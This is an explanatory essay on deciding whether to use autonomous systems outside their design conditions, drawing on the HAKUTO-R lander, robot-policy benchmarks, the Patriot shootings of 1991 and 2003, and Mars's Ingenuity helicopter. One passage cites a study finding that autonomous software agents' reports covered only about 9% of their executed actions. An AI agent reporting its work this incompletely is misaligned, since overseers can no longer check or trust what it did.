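# Explaining the decisions of autonomous systems used outside the conditions they were designed for

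## Why operating conditions depart from the design, and what the operator must decide

Autonomous systems are machines that choose some or all of their actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, planetary rovers, warehouse robots and some weapons. Engineers design such a system for certain conditions and test it in them. Users often face other conditions or want it to do a job nobody planned for, and someone must then decide whether to use it anyway.

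HAKUTO-R, an uncrewed lunar lander, crashed on 26 April 2023 after its operator, the Japanese company ispace, changed the landing site. In an analysis published a month later, ispace (2023) reported that the lander had slowed to under one metre per second and was upright, as intended, but its software put the altitude at zero when it was still about 5 km above the ground. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. Earlier in the descent, the measured altitude had jumped when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, the laser rangefinder measured the jump correctly. But a filter in the software discarded readings too far from the lander's own estimate, as a precaution against a broken sensor. ispace had changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately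 cover the terrain on the new approach.

The *design conditions* of a system are the environments, tasks, durations and hardware states for which its makers specified and tested it. The *operating conditions* are those in which it is used. HAKUTO-R's operating conditions differed from its design conditions in one feature, a cliff. The *operator* is the person who decides whether, where and with how much supervision to use the system, and may be a mission manager or a commander who never touches the controls. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) lists operators separately from the engineers and testers who develop a spacecraft's autonomy. This separation matters because the operator may not know what the tests covered.

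### How conditions depart from the design

Regulators certify a machine once. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that certification usually assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will stay the same over the system's life. They expect both the machine and its surroundings to change after certification.

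Operating conditions can depart from the design because the surroundings change. Many newer robots run on a learned *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation that comes from training on data. In these robots, a change of surroundings produces *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) measured the effect on robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It varied seven aspects of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated handling tasks: the layout of objects, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Under modest changes, the success rate fell from 95% to below 30%.

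Newer models do better on average, but their results vary a lot. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the ABot-M0 model on the same kinds of change without retraining it, and *ΔWAM* (2026) tested a controller of the same name.

| Condition | ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 96.75% | 98.2% |
| Changed background | 94.05% | 94.1% |
| Reworded instruction | 83.86% | 91.2% |
| Moved camera | 65.67% | 60.9% |
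| Changed starting state of the robot | 60.77% | 96.2% |

The two perform almost equally well in the original setting, but when the arm starts from a different position, one loses 36 points and the other loses two. An operator could not predict this from how large a change looks to a person. New lighting alters every pixel of the image, yet ABot-M0 still scored 94.92% under it. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so the figures do not isolate a cause. The tasks were also simulated, and in a real kitchen or warehouse several things will usually change at once.

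An opponent can change the operating conditions on purpose. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US Air Force, describes attacks that shut down trusted sensors and subtler attacks that corrupt the data flowing into a system. Corrupted data is worse for the operator because the display can still look normal.

An unchanged machine may also be given a new mission, as when HAKUTO-R's landing site was changed. Fisher and colleagues warn that the safety analysis is likely to break down completely when people apply a system in a way its designer did not anticipate. Longer or more intensive use is easier to overlook, because each hour resembles the one before. Patriot air-defence batteries in the 1991 Gulf War ran for days at a stretch, though their designers had expected short spells.

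Hardware degrades with use. Fisher and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a sensor that should update 20 times a second but slows to 10. Software can detect this by counting updates. It is harder to detect a sensor that keeps its rate but drifts out of calibration. How much the drift matters depends on which reading is affected. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) added noise at three rising levels to the inputs of GR00T N1.7, another robot model. As noise in the reported position of the gripper increased, the success rate fell from 59.5% to 33.5% and then to 16.5%. Noise in the joint readings made little difference (66%, 60% and 60.5%).

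Software changes too, through updates or because the system goes on learning. Suppose an operator received *ΔWAM* as a replacement for a rival controller. On the standard test, it scores within half a point of the best reported result, 98.6%. With a moved camera, it trails the best competitor by 14.9 points, but the operator could not tell this from the standard test. The operator would have no sign that their experience with the old controller was out of date.

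Last, people gradually stop following the manual. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical alarm systems. The designers presumably relied on those alarms in their safety case. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, describes how the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

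That grounding began with a malfunction, but most of these departures do not. A malfunctioning part no longer does what its specification requires. HAKUTO-R's rangefinder worked, and the filter rejected readings far from the estimate, as intended. ispace writes that the software "did not perform as expected", which is also fair, since the lander was expected to land safely. Software can match its specification and still fail at the task, because the specification assumes something about the world. The filter, a precaution against a broken sensor, caused the crash by rejecting correct readings. An operator checking for faults before launch would have found none.

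### The decision to deploy

Suppose the operator can send the system or keep it at home. Let *p* be the probability that it succeeds in the conditions at hand, *B* the benefit of a success and *C* the loss from a failure, both measured against keeping it at home. Sending it has an expected value of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

and keeping it at home has a value of zero. Sending is better when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

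*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Medicine has had this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease. Replacing *H* with *C* and multiplying top and bottom by *C* gives this rule's formula, *C*/(*B* + *C*).

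Suppose a successful mission is worth 1 and a failed one is worth −4, perhaps because failure destroys the vehicle. The mission is then worth running only if the probability of success is above 4/5, or 0.8. A system that succeeds 95% of the time is well above this threshold, and each mission is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on average. If the same system succeeds only 70% of the time in the new conditions, each mission is worth 0.70 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50. An operator who assumes the 95% success rate from testing still applies will wrongly expect a gain. At the lower rate, the operator should either not deploy the system or deploy it under supervision.

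Supervision lowers the threshold only if the supervisor notices a failing run in time to halt it before most of the damage. If that cuts the loss from a failure from 4 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5. The 70% system is then worth sending because it returns 0.40 per mission, minus the resources spent on supervision.

Across all 10,030 altered variants, ABot-M0 succeeded 80.03% of the time, almost exactly the threshold in the example. This average is too coarse for deciding whether to use the arm on a particular mission, because the success rate depends on which conditions have changed. The arm should be used if the lighting is new, but not if the camera has moved.

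Two operators can also agree on *p* and rightly decide differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by a weight for how much the decision-maker minds it relative to the disease. An operator who counts a lost vehicle double, so that *C* is 8, needs a success rate of about 89%. Hobbs and colleagues similarly note that the acceptable risk of failure differs between space missions. A disagreement over whether to deploy may therefore come entirely from how much each operator minds a loss, in which case explaining the machine will not resolve it.

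*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that expected-value reasoning belongs to "small worlds", where someone can list the possible states and consequences in advance, whereas much real decision-making happens in large worlds, where this is impossible. Benk and Sokol would have the decision-maker also ask whether to choose now, wait, seek advice or frame the problem differently. HAKUTO-R supports their objection up to a point, since ispace's simulations left out the event that mattered, and an operator who assigns 0.70 to a mission nobody has flown is partly guessing.

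The operator still has to choose, however, and can use the rule to see how much the decision depends on the guess. With a threshold of 0.8, every estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the same answer, so there is no need to argue about which is right. If the plausible range runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the answer depends on which estimate is right, so more testing or a cheaper first mission makes sense. Benk and Sokol recommend something similar.

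### What an explanation can add

An *explanation* here means information about why a system acted, what it assumes, or how well it will probably perform, given to help a person decide. When the operator is deciding whether to deploy the system, an explanation can make their estimate of *p* more accurate or show them how to raise *p*, for instance by putting the camera back where it was.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes this idea measurable by defining the value of an explanation as the improvement it brings to a specified decision. In the running example, suppose half of the available missions resemble the tests (*p* = 0.95), half do not (*p* = 0.70), and the operator cannot tell which is which. The average is 0.825, just above the threshold, so the operator sends the system every time and gains an average of 0.125 per mission. An explanation that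 distinguished the two kinds would let the operator send the system only on the first, raising the average gain over all missions to 0.375, so the explanation would be worth 0.25 per mission. If *p* for the harder missions were 0.85 instead, the same information would be worth nothing, however clear and accurate, because the operator should send the system on both kinds with or without it.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help only because people fail to extract everything the inputs contain. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which supplied explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. The proof assumes that the reasoner knows how inputs, predictions and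 outcomes are related. An operator lacks that knowledge outside the design conditions, so information from other sources, such as a record of what the tests covered, should be more useful there.

How useful an explanation is to the operator therefore depends heavily on what it explains. An explanation of HAKUTO-R's past action would be that the software stopped using the altimeter because its reading was too far from the software's estimate. This is true, and ispace could use it for the next lander. The National Academies use the word "explainability" only for such information about past actions. It can inform a later deployment, as DARPA, the US defence research agency, hoped when part of its explainable AI programme had people review an agent's past decisions. But it reaches the operator only after the system has acted, and it may lack detail. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026)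 compared autonomous software agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done, and found that the reports referred to about 9% of the executed actions. The reports tended to focus on outcomes, which leaves an operator little to check.

An account of the *assumptions* behind the action would include the rule that a large gap between the sensor's reading and the estimate means the sensor is broken. Anyone with a map of the new approach could have tested that assumption before launch. We can't know whether this would have saved the lander, but no other information in this story connects directly to the change of landing site.

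An estimate of *likely success* bears most directly on *p*, but it is only as good as its assumptions. A simulation without the cliff would presumably have produced a reassuring number. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) make the same point about machine learning in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*. A supervisor who knows that a model scored 99% in testing still doesn't know whether the present case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. They add that if the system also indicates that its inputs lie outside its training data, the supervisor should treat its high confidence as useless.

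The National Academies doubt that people can absorb long explanations during a fast operation, and some researchers they cite would provide the information in training, planning and briefings instead. The operator usually decides whether to deploy the system during this quieter period, when there is more time to absorb an explanation.

### Trust, and awareness of the situation

Operators seldom calculate *p* and instead go by how far they trust the machine. Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish it from *reliance*, which is whether the person actually delegates, supervises or takes over. *Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Overtrust* exceeds the system's capability, and *undertrust* falls short of it. Undertrust is also a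 problem, because a reliable machine then goes unused.

A person's trust can become badly calibrated without changing, because trust that suited a 95% system becomes overtrust when conditions change and the system drops to 70%. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call *temporal specificity*, the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time and from one context to another. They use *resolution* for the degree to which differences in capability produce differences in trust. Someone who feels about equally comfortable with the 95% system and the 70% one has poor resolution. Under the rule above, this may lead to the wrong decision, because the threshold lies between the two. Mistaking 95% for 99% would not change the decision, since both are above the threshold.

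*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise focuses on whether users' judgments and reliance track a system's capability under the operating conditions they encounter, more than on whether average trust is high or low. *CRiDiT* (2026) logged people's trust in an AI system step by step and found that trust largely failed to respond when the system got worse. One participant's trust began at 0.658, when the system merited 0.925. The merited level then fell to about 0.73, but the participant's trust did not change. It later rose to 0.876 for no reason visible in the system's performance, turning undertrust into overtrust. This example comes from a single session with a non-expert on legal questions, which is very different from operating a robot in the field.

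Reported trust may also be the wrong thing to measure. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, discuss an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance raised the trust people reported without a corresponding change in their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed would calibrate the behaviour instead. This seems right for a decision to deploy, since the loss results from what the operator does.

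Sound reliance also depends on *situation awareness*, a concept from aviation research. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) matches explanations to these levels, with information about the current state of the world at the first, the agent's current decision-making at the second, and its future behaviour at the third. Someone following HAKUTO-R's descent would have reached the first level by noticing that the altimeter reading had jumped. They would have reached the second by understanding that the software had stopped using the altimeter and estimated that the lander was near the ground, and the third by foreseeing that the lander would keep descending slowly until it ran out of fuel.

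Deciding whether to deploy a system relies on projection, and there is some evidence that information supporting projection mainly helps people decide when to refuse. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which operators accepted or rejected a software agent's proposals. Adding the agent's uncertainty to a display of its reasoning raised correct acceptances by 2% and correct rejections by 14%.

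## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence system, failed in two wars unlike the one it was designed for. In 1991 a battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Each time, specialists already knew of a weakness that contributed to the failures, but the crews never received that information in a form they could use.

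### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot's designers expected it to fight in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. To avoid detection, a battery would operate for only a few hours in one place. These details come from *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Patriot faced Scuds for the first time in the Gulf War. The Army instead placed batteries in fixed positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel to defend against these ballistic missiles, which flew at about Mach 5.

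Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would appear next. It then processed only the radar returns from a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. If an object appeared inside the gate, the software confirmed the track. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time put the gate in the wrong place.

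The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so that one hour was 36,000. To convert the count into seconds, the software had to multiply it by one tenth, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. One tenth is a repeating binary fraction, 0.000110011…, much as one third is a repeating decimal. GAO attributes the error to the computer's 24-bit registers, which limited the precision of the conversion. Its figures fit a register that kept 23 digits after the binary point and dropped the rest. The stored value would then be 838,860 / 2²³ instead of 838,860.8 / 2²³, which is too small by

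0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds per count.

In 100 hours the clock makes 3,600,000 counts, and the error grows to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

The same calculation reproduces all the clock errors that GAO lists. The last column of the table below extrapolates from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift of the gate (%) |
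|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives elsewhere. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large.

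The error was harmless under the conditions the system was designed for. After four hours, with an aircraft approaching at Mach 2, the gate would have been off by about 9 metres. The shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, and the Army was now using the system against faster targets and running it for longer. Engineers would have had little reason to notice the error in tests that matched the original mission.

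### A warning without a number

The US Army learned of the drift from Israel. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their batteries, but US commanders decided against it because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data. Army officials assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time, so they thought the case was unusual, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way.

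This was true, but the message did not specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for about 100 hours when a Scud arrived on 25 February, so it had been started at about the time of the message. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks. In addition to the 28 people killed, 97 were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

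The project office could have calculated how long Patriot could run before it stopped tracking Scuds. Its officials told GAO that this would happen once the range gate had shifted by 50%. If the gate shifts by 20% in eight hours, it shifts by 50% in 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A usable warning could have told operators to restart at least every eight hours, and that after 20 hours of continuous running the system would not engage Scuds. It might also have told neighbouring batteries to restart at different times, since six of them shared the defence of Dhahran.

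Following this advice would have taken a battery out of action about 0.3% of the time, so even a commander who doubted the figure would have had good reason to restart. The actual message gave no threshold, and GAO's account of it mentions no instruction to restart. The promise of new software may have encouraged crews to wait.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, argues that the Army did not give the correction priority because specialists discounted the possibility of long runs, which they did because Patriot's users and its software contractors had too little contact. The evidence for low priority is mixed. The office released the correction five days after receiving the Israeli data, and officials blamed the later delay on arranging transport in wartime. But the lack of contact does explain why nobody calculated the limit. The office knew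 the drift rate but not how long batteries ran, and the crews, who knew the running times, did not know the drift rate.

A restart would have let Alpha Battery track the Scud, though its interceptors might still have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute about how well Patriot performed against Scuds.

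### An automatic mode from another war

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls an engineer at the prime contractor telling him that they had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person had given Safeguard permission to engage, the computer did most of the rest. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for nuclear war, in which almost anything approaching would be hostile and a missed warhead would be catastrophic. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are also friendly aircraft.

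When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control each step. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no friendly aircraft was hit, and the Army came to rely on the mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks, but could not persuade the system's developers or trainers. His account is partly meant to vindicate himself, but a technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

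In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, destroying eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the Board concluded that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were a poor match for these conditions. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, as they would have to in a heavy missile attack.

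The mix of traffic affects how much an alarm means. US units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a low error rate of about one in 20,000. But they made only 11 engagements, by the count in Hawley's earlier article for the Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles into the same air traffic, two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The software could have been equally good at telling missiles from aircraft in both cases, but a crew in the actual war had far more reason to doubt a missile symbol.

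### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Royal Air Force's inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

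The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They checked for an IFF reply and got none. With about a minute to decide, they fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed. Hawley lists 11 engagements by US batteries in the war, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so this Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged.

The crew could see from the symbol how the software had classified the object, but they needed to know how little evidence that classification required. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training. An instructor could have explained the system's assumptions months earlier in one sentence, by telling operators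 that a friendly aircraft descending towards them with a broken transponder may look like a missile.

That would have helped the crew interpret the missing IFF reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. A missing reply was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than it appeared. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may not have affected the outcome. The inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, in which case the aircraft would presumably not have replied in either mode. The airmen did not know of the fault, because some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

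The battery was also isolated, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence considered that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But they had been trained to engage early, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile.

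### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby so that it could not launch. On 2 April, a battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile, and the tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher had the same effect as ordering it to fire. The system fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The Register (2004) named the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

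Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. The Defense Science Board writes, as Hawley did in 2011, that it classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2017 Hawley said instead that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for its target and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* supports the later account, describing how Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

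If the later version is right, an explanation of the classification would not have helped and might have done harm. The track presumably had the speed and path of a ballistic missile, so a list of the software's reasons would have looked convincing. The tactical director needed a prediction that a launcher would fire if readied. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

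The standby procedure was meant to restore human control, but it also changed the operating conditions and gave an ordinary preparatory command a new, lethal effect. The Army later replaced the procedure with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's explicit consent before each engagement.

### Whose failure it was

US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated the Tornado's loss and found that the aircraft's IFF had failed, that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and that nobody had been negligent (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the IFF had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but it also counted the classification criteria, training, communications and airspace planning as contributory factors. The British view is more convincing because IFF was known to be unreliable. Over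 tens of thousands of flights, some friendly aircraft were bound not to reply, and a safe classification rule had to allow for them.

Hawley emphasises trust. In a 2004 report to the Army, his team blamed "automation misuse" (crews relied on the system without question) and "undisciplined automation" (designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the rest). In terms of trust calibration, the crews overtrusted Patriot, but the Army had taught them to trust it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote" drills and a "blind faith in technology". The crews' trust may have been appropriate for ballistic missiles, since Patriot dealt with all nine, but training gave them no reason to trust it less when the screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile.

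*Machine Failing* argues that better crews would probably not have made much difference, because they had so little time and information to overrule the software. It attributes the failures to a development process in which soldiers try a system only when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. It also rejects the idea that these were "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex, fast-moving systems. Ghost tracks might fit the term because they arose from an unexpected interaction, but the IFF problem does not, because both crews and pilots knew of it. Pilots feared flying near Patriots, whose radars often locked on to them, and on 25 March an F-16 pilot responded to a lock by destroying a Patriot battery with a missile.

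Hawley uses Perrow's term, but otherwise the disagreement is smaller than it looks. He also traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, testers and trainers had made years earlier, and he considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch a near-autonomous system for hours and then intervene correctly within a minute. The Defense Science Board's main remedy, more control by operators, depends on what they have learned before an engagement, because a minute is enough time to act on a known weakness but probably not to discover one.

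### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, found that the revision did not radically change it. In 2026 President Trump ordered another update by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so the requirements below are those of the 2023 text.

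The directive requires developers to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic operating environments, against opponents who adapt. If the system changes, for example through new software or machine learning, it must be tested again. If a weapon has already passed senior review, a substantial change in its intended mission, environment or targets can trigger a new review. However, the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, and Patriot's missile-defence role appears to fit that description.

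The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing and operator training. This provision is the closest to the Dhahran case, in which unchanged software ran for longer than its designers intended. It would have helped only if someone had told the commanders that 100 hours was too long. The directive also requires training that teaches operators a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions, and controls that show its status clearly. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had no such reminder of the system's status.

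Hawley gives a reason for caution about how much such rules achieve. He writes that systems like Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined it and it had little effect on how the Army developed or used them. In practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootings to its training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

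## The Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, planned for five flights and flown 72 times

Patriot's crews depended on distant specialists to tell them about weaknesses in its software, but Ingenuity's operators were the specialists. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built the small helicopter, with help from the company AeroVironment, and planned its flights on Mars, which ran from April 2021 to January 2024. They often sent it into conditions they knew they had not designed it for. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the original plan was for up to five test flights over 30 days. Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years and flew more than 30 times as far as planned.

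### What the navigation system assumed

Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer Ingenuity from Earth. The team sent instructions before each flight, and the helicopter had to track its own position, speed and orientation. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, explains the method in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. An *inertial measurement unit* measured accelerations and rotations, and the software added these up to estimate how the helicopter had moved. Small errors added up too, so a downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second to help correct them. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where features seen moments earlier should now appear, and used any mismatch to correct its estimate.

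This works only if the ground has visible features. To simplify the calculation, the engineers had the software treat all features as lying on flat ground. When the ground rises, features closer to the camera cross the picture faster, and the software wrongly registers this as movement of the helicopter. The error mainly affects the estimated heading, so the helicopter flies in the wrong direction. The team chose the first airfield to suit the assumption. Ground height there varied by only about 10% of the flight height, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter*.

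### A lost picture on Flight 6

About 54 seconds into Flight 6, on 22 May 2021, the system lost one picture. Every later picture then had the wrong timestamp, which mattered more than the missing picture itself. A helicopter flying at 4 metres per second moves 13 cm between frames, so if the timestamps were out by one frame, the software would have been correcting a false error of 13 cm 30 times a second. Ingenuity tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees but landed safely, about 5 metres from its target. The engineers had designed the controls to tolerate timing errors. They had also programmed the software to ignore the camera just before landing, which stopped the oscillation.

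The team reconstructed all this from the flight data. It hypothesized that taking large colour photographs had overloaded the processor (NASA, *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps*, 2021), so Flights 7 and 8 took none. Because the fault was rare, two uneventful flights could not confirm the hypothesis, but the team lost only some photographs by taking the precaution. It then planned a software update that would detect and correct wrong times, so that Flight 9 could take colour pictures again.

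The repair worked for 46 flights. *NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter flies again after unscheduled landing* (2023) reports that on Flight 53, in July 2023, the system lost more pictures than the new software could handle, and Ingenuity made its first emergency landing. The repair was also designed for limited conditions, and the team learned those limits two years after making it.

### Flying over uneven ground

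On Flight 9, in July 2021, the team knowingly violated the flat-ground assumption to cross Séítah, a region of sandy ripples and slopes that Ingenuity's companion rover, Perseverance, could not easily drive through. Before the flight, Grip and the chief engineer, Bob Balaram, described the errors they expected in NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9* (2021). The helicopter's altitude might vary by a few metres, which was harmless at that height, but heading errors could make it land tens of metres off target.

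After simulating the flight, the team changed the plan to slow the helicopter where it dipped into an eroded crater, because an early heading error takes it further off course the farther it still has to fly. The team also adjusted the navigation settings and chose a landing area with a 50-metre radius. Grip writes in NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* that Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre. Over the 625-metre route, a constant heading error of about 4.3 degrees would cause a miss of that size, and an error of 5 degrees would put the helicopter outside the landing area.

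The team had predicted the kind of error correctly but had very little margin. Their warning was still far more useful than the one Patriot crews received about "very long run times", because it included the assumption and the rough size of the error, so the planners could choose a landing area accordingly.

In November 2022 the team installed software that used elevation maps to correct for uneven ground and let Ingenuity steer away from hazards when landing. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) describes the first flight with it, an 18-second hop. But Travis Brown, a later chief engineer, writes in NASA's *The Long Wait* that steering around hazards during an emergency landing could have been fatal. Engineers discovered this a month before Flight 53 and disabled the combination just in time. Patriot's standby procedure was also a precaution with a dangerous side effect, but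 nobody caught it before the shooting.

### Thinner air and a faster rotor

The engineers had prepared Ingenuity for air densities between 0.0145 and 0.0185 kg/m³, which they expected in the first few months after landing. At the lower limit, the rotors could produce at least 30% more thrust than hovering required. By September 2021 the density was falling with the seasons and might reach 0.012 kg/m³. Grip warned in NASA's *Flying on Mars Is Getting Harder and Harder* (2021) that this could reduce the thrust margin to 8%, too little for safe climbs and manoeuvres.

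Thrust is roughly proportional to air density and to the square of the rotor speed. This reproduces Grip's figure, since

1.30 × 0.012 / 0.0145 ≈ 1.08.

The team proposed raising the speed from 2,537 to 2,700 revolutions per minute, which multiplies thrust by

(2,700 / 2,537)² ≈ 1.13

and would restore the margin to about 22%. But nobody had run the rotors that fast, even on Earth. The blade tips would come closer to the speed of sound, where drag rises sharply, and the faster spin might set off damaging vibrations.

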